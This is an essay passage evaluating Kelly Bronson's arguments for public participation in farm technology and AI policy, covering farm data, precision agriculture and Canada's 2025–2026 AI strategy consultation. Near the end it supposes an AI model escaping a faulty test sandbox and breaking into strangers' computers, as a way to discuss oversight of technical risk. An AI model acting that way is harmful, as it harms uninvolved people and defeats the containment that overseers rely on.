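Rose and Chilvers (2018), in *Agriculture 4.0*, share Bronson's aim and call her suggestions useful, but they found little, if any, evidence that anyone had tested a responsible innovation framework in smart farming. They write that such frameworks "serve little practical purpose" if nobody knows whether they affect what innovators do. They propose introducing a trial version into design teams, observing whether the teams work differently, and revising it based on the designers' feedback.

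This is a fair demand for evidence, but it would be premature as a verdict on Bronson, because her article had appeared only that February and Eastwood's the year before. Research on participation in general had still not met the demand four years later. Reynolds, Kennedy and Symons (2022), in *If deliberation is the answer, what is the question?*, surveyed the scholarship that advocates public participation in science and technology. They found some ad hoc evidence of progress but no robust evaluation, and concluded that the advocates had failed to meet even a minimal burden of proof. Chilvers and Kearnes (2019), in *Remaking Participation in Science and Democracy*, are more sympathetic to participation and credit it with notable successes, but they also say that it has often struggled to increase public trust or make innovation more responsive to society.

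How much this damages Bronson's case depends on what participation is for. Reynolds and colleagues sort advocates' aims into three groups: making better decisions, honouring widely held norms, and moving power away from technical elites. Bronson has all three aims, and each has to be judged differently. To find out whether juries improve decisions, a government could hold them for some research programmes and not for others, then compare the results years later. To find out whether juries move power, it would only need to check whether the money went somewhere different after the jury met. The claim that people deserve a hearing when a decision threatens their livelihood doesn't depend on better results, just as a defendant's right to speak doesn't depend on whether it makes verdicts more accurate. But this argument supports only a hearing. Bronson also says that inclusion has been suggested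 as a way to get fairer outcomes and build trust, and evidence could refute those claims.

Rose and Chilvers also think Bronson's idea of inclusion is too narrow, because it relies on organisers inviting people to special events. Farmers already discuss technology with vets, advisers and seed merchants, at livestock markets and on social media, and researchers could map what they say there. This seems right, and Bronson's own fieldwork supports it. Officials could learn what Saskatchewan's organic farmers thought about the ownership of seed from their campaign and lawsuit, without holding a citizens' jury. But the government did not act on what it knew, so better listening alone would not have solved the problem in their case.

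### Cost and delay

Participation also takes time and money, and Reynolds and colleagues argue that this burden is greater than it appears and may fall disproportionately on people who are already disadvantaged. This is a problem for Bronson, because she wants to recruit those people. She says organic farming takes more labour than conventional farming and makes tasks harder to reschedule. A grower who spends three days on a jury in May may lose part of a crop, while a machinery company can send a salaried employee. Organisers can reduce the unfairness by paying participants and meeting in winter. They should also be reluctant to ask for three days of anyone's time if they don't intend to change their own plans as a result.

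Rose and Chilvers report that some innovators think public involvement will slow a product's path to market and expose confidential information, although they also cite research in which open innovation and responsible innovation worked well together. Delay can also harm the public. If the Smart Seeder does cut emissions, each season without it means higher emissions.

The risk of delay is greatest at the early stage that Bronson prefers. When nobody yet knows a technology's effects, there is always another group it might affect and another question to discuss. If researchers had to settle all of these before starting, they could never do the experiments that would answer some of them. Bronson does not ask for this. Her juries collect criticism and cannot veto anything, so they could hold up a project for a few weeks but not stop it. This lack of power makes her proposal easy to ignore, but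 also fairly safe. Giving participants more control would bring back some of the risk of delay.

A government could limit both problems by consulting people about a whole research programme instead of a single project. A jury lasting several days, with pay and travel for its members, might use a noticeable share of a $425,000 grant, and it would meet after officials had already settled on a seeder. One jury on the whole programme of seeding research would cost less per project and could consider alternatives to new machinery. Rose and Chilvers recommend this wider view because responsible innovation has tended to concentrate on prominent new technologies and neglect low-tech methods and the improvements farmers devise themselves.

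## What the argument says about farm data and AI

Bronson moved from studying seeds to studying data after seeing what Monsanto was buying. In *Science and Society at the White House*, a 2023 episode of the podcast The Received Wisdom, she recalled that many of the company's seed patents were about to expire and that it seemed to be putting its research money into data science. In 2013 it had paid US$930 million for Climate Corporation, which made digital tools for farmers. New tractors carry sensors that record soil and crop conditions. The manufacturers combine the readings from many farms and sell farmers advice based on them.

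Bronson's book *The Immaculate Conception of Data* (2022) is about how people talk about farm data. According to the University of Ottawa, she did fieldwork with corporate scientists, farmers who use the data, and activist "hackers" who build open-source alternatives. The activists want farmers to control the data and the companies want to keep control themselves, but Bronson found that both described data as powerful and raw, with no human choices in them. The book's title is her name for this shared view. According to Sullivan's (2023) review, Bronson's interviewees described data as "untouched by the human". Bronson thinks they use the idea because it makes their work look legitimate, not because anyone has fooled them.

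Someone always chooses what to measure, and opening farm data to more users doesn't change that choice. Bronson writes in *Four reasons we should think twice about a data-driven approach* that most farm data come from a few crops, such as corn, canola and soy, because the farms that grow them can pay for machinery, chemicals and advice. Even if activists put all those data online and every reading were accurate, a vegetable grower would still find little about vegetables.

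FieldScripts, a Monsanto product that Bronson described in 2018, shows how such choices can lead to a sale. A secret algorithm used data about a farmer's field to pick the "best match" among seeds and draw up a planting "prescription" that varied the seeding rate across the field. The recommended seeds were Monsanto's own hybrids, and the company's chemicals came with them. A Monsanto employee or seed dealer delivered the prescription and sold the farmer the products.

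Secrecy is only part of the problem. If an algorithm chooses only among Monsanto's seeds, publishing the code will not add a competitor's seed to the list. Seed dealers have long recommended their own brands, and farmers could discount that advice. A recommendation that seems to be based on data from their own fields is harder to discount. A farmer could test the recommendation by planting one strip differently and comparing the harvests, but that would not reveal what else the company was doing with the data. Bronson suspects that suppliers could use farm data to predict which products farmers need most and charge more for them. She presents this as an inference, since outsiders cannot inspect the companies' systems.

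Reviewers largely accepted the book's central idea. In *A Discussion of The Immaculate Conception of Data by Kelly Bronson* (Legun, Blancaneaux and colleagues, 2023), an edited conversation among 16 members of an academic book club, participants found it convincing that talk of pure data hides the power behind them. They were less sure about the activists. One participant thought few people in alternative farming were so enthusiastic about data. Another said companies and activists may both trust algorithms but value different data. These are fair criticisms. People who build data platforms are likely to believe in data, so interviews with them can't show what critics of agribusiness in general think.

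Sullivan adds that Bronson's activists are often highly trained, and that many Indigenous people and farm workers would probably see data differently. Omitting their views is awkward for Bronson, since farm workers count as rights holders. The book does predict that automation will turn many farm workers into "machine minders" whose skills no longer matter. Legun and colleagues also questioned how far the argument applies outside North America. Strömberg (2023), in *"Flawless" data*, wanted to hear more from smallholders in the Global South and more about the fossil fuels, minerals and cheap labour that the machines depend on. Bronson has since discussed those material demands in her comments on AI.

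### Whether precision agriculture helps the environment

Precision agriculture uses data to adjust fertiliser, pesticide or water to the needs of each part of a field. Companies and governments promote it as a way to make farming greener. Bronson did not dismiss this hope in the *Four reasons* post, but she saw no hard evidence that any digital technology did better than established methods such as cover cropping and longer crop rotations. She also thought the academic literature had more grand claims than multi-year field trials.

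*Reviewing the evidence on precision agriculture and environmental sustainability*, which Bronson and colleagues published in January 2026, supports the complaint about grand claims but is more encouraging about the technology. Of the 444 publications it covered, only 54, about 12%, presented evidence from field trials or modelling, and the review found that some academics make claims about sustainability without adequate evidence. However, 45 of the 54 showed benefits, such as lower use of fertiliser, pesticide or water, better soil, or lower emissions. The notes to Bronson's PolCommTech interview mention only the benefits, stating that the paper "demonstrates that precision agriculture use leads to environmental benefits".

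Forty-five out of 54 is a high proportion, but a farmer cannot infer from it how likely the technology is to work, partly because researchers are more likely to publish successful trials. The largest share of the evidence concerns grain farms that vary their fertiliser across a field. These farms used less fertiliser than controls or uniform spreading. The focus on grain fits Bronson's point that the industry has concentrated on commodity crops. The evidence does not answer her question about cover crops and rotations, because a comparison with uniform spreading does not test them.

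The review makes it hard to dismiss the environmental promise as hype. When a grain farmer spreads less fertiliser, less of it can run off into rivers, whoever owns the data. Bronson's objection about power still holds, because the same tool can both reduce pollution and tie the farmer to one supplier. But a government that followed her advice and slowed the technology down to consult people would give up a benefit that her own paper documents.

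### Public ownership and data centres

The *Four reasons* post ends with a call to move decision-making power from a small number of corporations to a wider group of citizens. Bronson's main policy proposals on AI rely more on the state. With Anne Pasek, who studies media and the environment at Trent University, she led a white paper called *Challenges and Opportunities for a Made-In-Canada Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. It argues that Canada should stay out of the race to build the biggest general-purpose model. The University of Ottawa lists four recommendations:

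- create a Crown corporation, a company owned by the state, to run a public cloud
- regulate AI in housing and labour markets
- give priority to data-centre corridors that use renewable energy
- set bright-line rules for the use of algorithms in policing and defence

None of these four measures in itself gives the people affected a say in decisions. A Crown corporation would answer to a minister instead of shareholders, but Canada's publicly funded seed breeding still favoured large farms. A public cloud could likewise serve officials' priorities unless its users had some power over it, such as seats on the board.

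Regulation can protect people better than participation does. If a city asked a citizens' jury whether police should use an algorithm to decide whom to stop, most jurors might be people the police rarely stop, and they might approve it. A bright-line rule against the practice would protect the minority whom police stop often, however the jury voted. People could still help write the rule, but it would then apply without anyone having to win the argument again.

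Participation matters more for the data-centre corridors because people live beside them. According to PolCommTech's summary of the November 2026 interview, Bronson discussed the energy and water that very large data centres use. She argued that measuring only watts or carbon narrows both the problem and the possible solutions. She also said that companies often put data centres on Indigenous land and in communities that extraction and colonialism have already marginalised. She wants a full life-cycle view of AI that includes mining, manufacturing, labour and data.

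Suppose two proposed data centres would draw the same amount of hydroelectric power. They would score the same on a carbon count, even if one community had agreed to its project for a share of the revenue and the other had first read about its project in a newspaper. The measurements still matter, because neither community could judge its project without knowing how much water it would take. Researchers could also count how often companies choose Indigenous land, but the summary gives no figures.

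Bronson's case for participation is strongest where a project affects Indigenous land. Canadian governments have a constitutional duty to consult Indigenous peoples when a decision may affect their rights. A First Nation therefore does not have to show that it has special knowledge of data centres or that its members' livelihoods depend on the site. However, the duty does not usually give a First Nation a veto, so a government can consult properly and still approve the project.

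### Canada's AI consultation and strategy

Bronson also criticised Canada's AI strategy in the interview. According to PolCommTech, she argued that the strategy assumes AI benefits the public and lacks a process for affected communities and workers to help define what counts as strategic value. The episode summary doesn't include her view of the public consultation that came before the strategy. But the consultation could be judged against her 2018 proposals that organisers start early, seek out rights holders and discuss what a technology is for.

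The consultation on Canada's next AI strategy ran from 1 to 31 October 2025, before the government had written the strategy. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) reports that over 11,300 participants gave more than 64,600 responses to 26 questions. It was the largest consultation in the department's history. But most of the questions assumed that Canada should expand its AI industry and adopt more AI. The department asked how Canada could grow its research edge, get "more and stronger AI industrial champions" and remove barriers to adoption. A few questions were about regulation and public trust. The department did not ask whether Canadians wanted faster adoption, and none of its questions mentioned job losses or environmental damage.

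Respondents raised both subjects anyway, and many warned of an AI bubble. The questionnaire therefore did less to keep out awkward subjects than the New Brunswick roundtable had. It was worse at reaching rights holders, because an open online form mostly attracts people who already follow the subject. Of the 1,860 respondents who named their sector, 645 worked in information technology and only 60 in natural resources, which covers farming, forestry, mining, oil and gas. These figures are a rough guide, since most participants did not name a sector. Agriculture later became one of the strategy's five priority sectors. The survey also involved no deliberation, because respondents did not hear from one another.

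The government also appointed a Task Force of experts. Teresa Scassa, a law scholar, describes the resulting controversy in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*. The Task Force had no Black member until a group of Black academics complained and the government added a law student. Civil-society groups objected that the deadline was too tight, that the Task Force lacked human rights experts and civil-society representatives, and that the survey favoured particular outcomes. They boycotted the consultation and set up their own People's Consultation on AI, which accepted submissions until 15 March 2026. Scassa points out that the department's summary never mentions the controversy. The boycott may have been justified, but it also kept some of the strongest critics out of the responses the government would cite.

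The department then used language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sort the responses into themes, and human reviewers checked the results. It called the outcome "unbiased", the kind of claim Bronson's book warns against. Somebody had to decide what the themes were and which belonged in the conclusion. Scassa recounts that the law professor Michael Geist ran the Task Force's reports through two language models and got different results. Geist argued that the department had softened the findings to suggest a consensus.

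Scassa found a similar change in the department's account of the public responses. Respondents had called for strict regulation and penalties, but the conclusion reported a "general consensus" on transparency, accountability and governance, supported by certification standards, audits and literacy programmes. Her criticism is slightly harsh, because the conclusion also mentions strict liability laws. Outsiders could make these criticisms only because the government had published the raw responses and the Task Force's reports. A farmer with a FieldScripts prescription had no comparable material to check it against.

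The Government of Canada released its strategy, AI for All, on 4 June 2026. In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI, writes that the strategy reflects the participants' voices. It does take up their calls for Canadian-controlled infrastructure, privacy protection and education about AI. It also aims to raise the share of businesses that use AI from 12% to 60% by 2034, although many respondents had urged caution.

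The strategy calls low literacy and low trust the "binding constraints" on deeper use of AI, and it promises free training for all Canadians. This resembles the deficit model because it attributes people's reluctance partly to a lack of knowledge. But the strategy also promises modern privacy and online safety laws, which could give people better reasons to trust AI than training would.

Bronson's charge that the strategy takes for granted that AI is good is partly right. The Government of Canada acknowledges hard questions about jobs, privacy and sustainability. According to *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026), Mark Carney said at the launch that the question was whether AI would improve the lives of all Canadians "or benefit only a few", which Bronson would also ask. But the 60% adoption target does not depend on the answer. A vegetable grower who replaced pickers with robots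 would count towards it whether or not anyone in the district was better off.

Baxter (2026), in *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy*, described the strategy as light on timelines and details. Conservatives and independent experts made the same complaint in Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026). The missing details make the strategy hard to judge, but they also leave room for upstream engagement. The government could still ask farm workers what would be a good use of AI in agriculture before it decides which projects to fund.

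### Hype and technical danger

According to PolCommTech, Bronson argued in the interview that hype keeps decisions in the hands of industry and engineers. For her, hype ranges from promises that AI will solve global hunger to talk of the "probability of doom", a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. Her example was the fully autonomous greenhouse.

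The greenhouse illustrates the first half of the claim. The episode's notes link to a news story about Jay Willmot, a farmer whose machine-grown lettuce might reduce Canada's reliance on American greens. If people discuss such a project only as an answer to hunger or dependence on imports, questions about who loses work and how much energy the building uses can seem petty. But Sullivan notes that leafy greens are among the crops that often still need human labour. Automating them would therefore affect workers whom grain machinery never replaced.

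The claim about doom is less convincing. A warning that AI could kill everyone may persuade people that only engineers are qualified to decide, but it is also a good reason to take the decision away from the companies building AI. The worry also extends beyond the industry, as the Government of Canada reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. If officials let the public set the agenda, the public might well include catastrophic risk.

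A stronger objection from AI safety is that some dangers are technical. Suppose a company tests a model's hacking skills in a simulation that the testers believe is sealed, but a set-up mistake has connected it to the internet, and the model breaks into a stranger's computers. Finding the faulty connection and explaining the model's behaviour would take people who can read the logs and rerun the test, and local knowledge would not help them.

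Before Bronson joined the 2023 episode of The Received Wisdom, co-host Jack Stilgoe, who co-wrote the responsible innovation framework that Bronson adapted, complained that AI companies treat problems such as racism in their models as an engineering challenge without any politics. His complaint is reasonable when applied to bias, because people disagree about what a fair answer would be. It fits the imagined break-in less well, because nearly everyone agrees that a model should not attack a stranger's computer, and the hard part is building one that doesn't.

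One possible reply is that engineers should measure such risks while the public helps decide which of them are acceptable. The interview summary does not attribute this reply to Bronson, but it is consistent with her view that evidence has a place in policy. The imagined break-in lends the reply some support, because the owners of the computers would not have agreed to take part in the test and so would be an affected public in Bronson's sense. Engineers can estimate how likely such an escape is, but their training does not prepare them to decide how much risk a company may impose on strangers for the sake of safer models, or how soon it must tell the victims.

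The division of labour is harder to maintain in practice. Engineers also decide which dangers to test for, and the public won't get to judge a risk that nobody measures. Companies may be the only ones with access to their strongest models. People would then have to judge a risk using figures from the company that wants to take it. Independent testers would help with both problems, so useful public participation depends on technical expertise outside the companies.

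Bronson's idea of rights holders helps an organiser choose whom to invite when a decision threatens some people's livelihoods much more than others', as with a data centre or a seeding machine. It doesn't help when a model could endanger everyone, because everyone is then a rights holder. Elected legislatures are better suited to setting limits for a whole population, although a Canadian law would have limited effect on a model that a foreign company trains abroad. A citizens' jury also could not meet in the hours after a model had broken into a hospital's network, but it could advise Parliament beforehand on when a company must stop a test and whom the company must tell.
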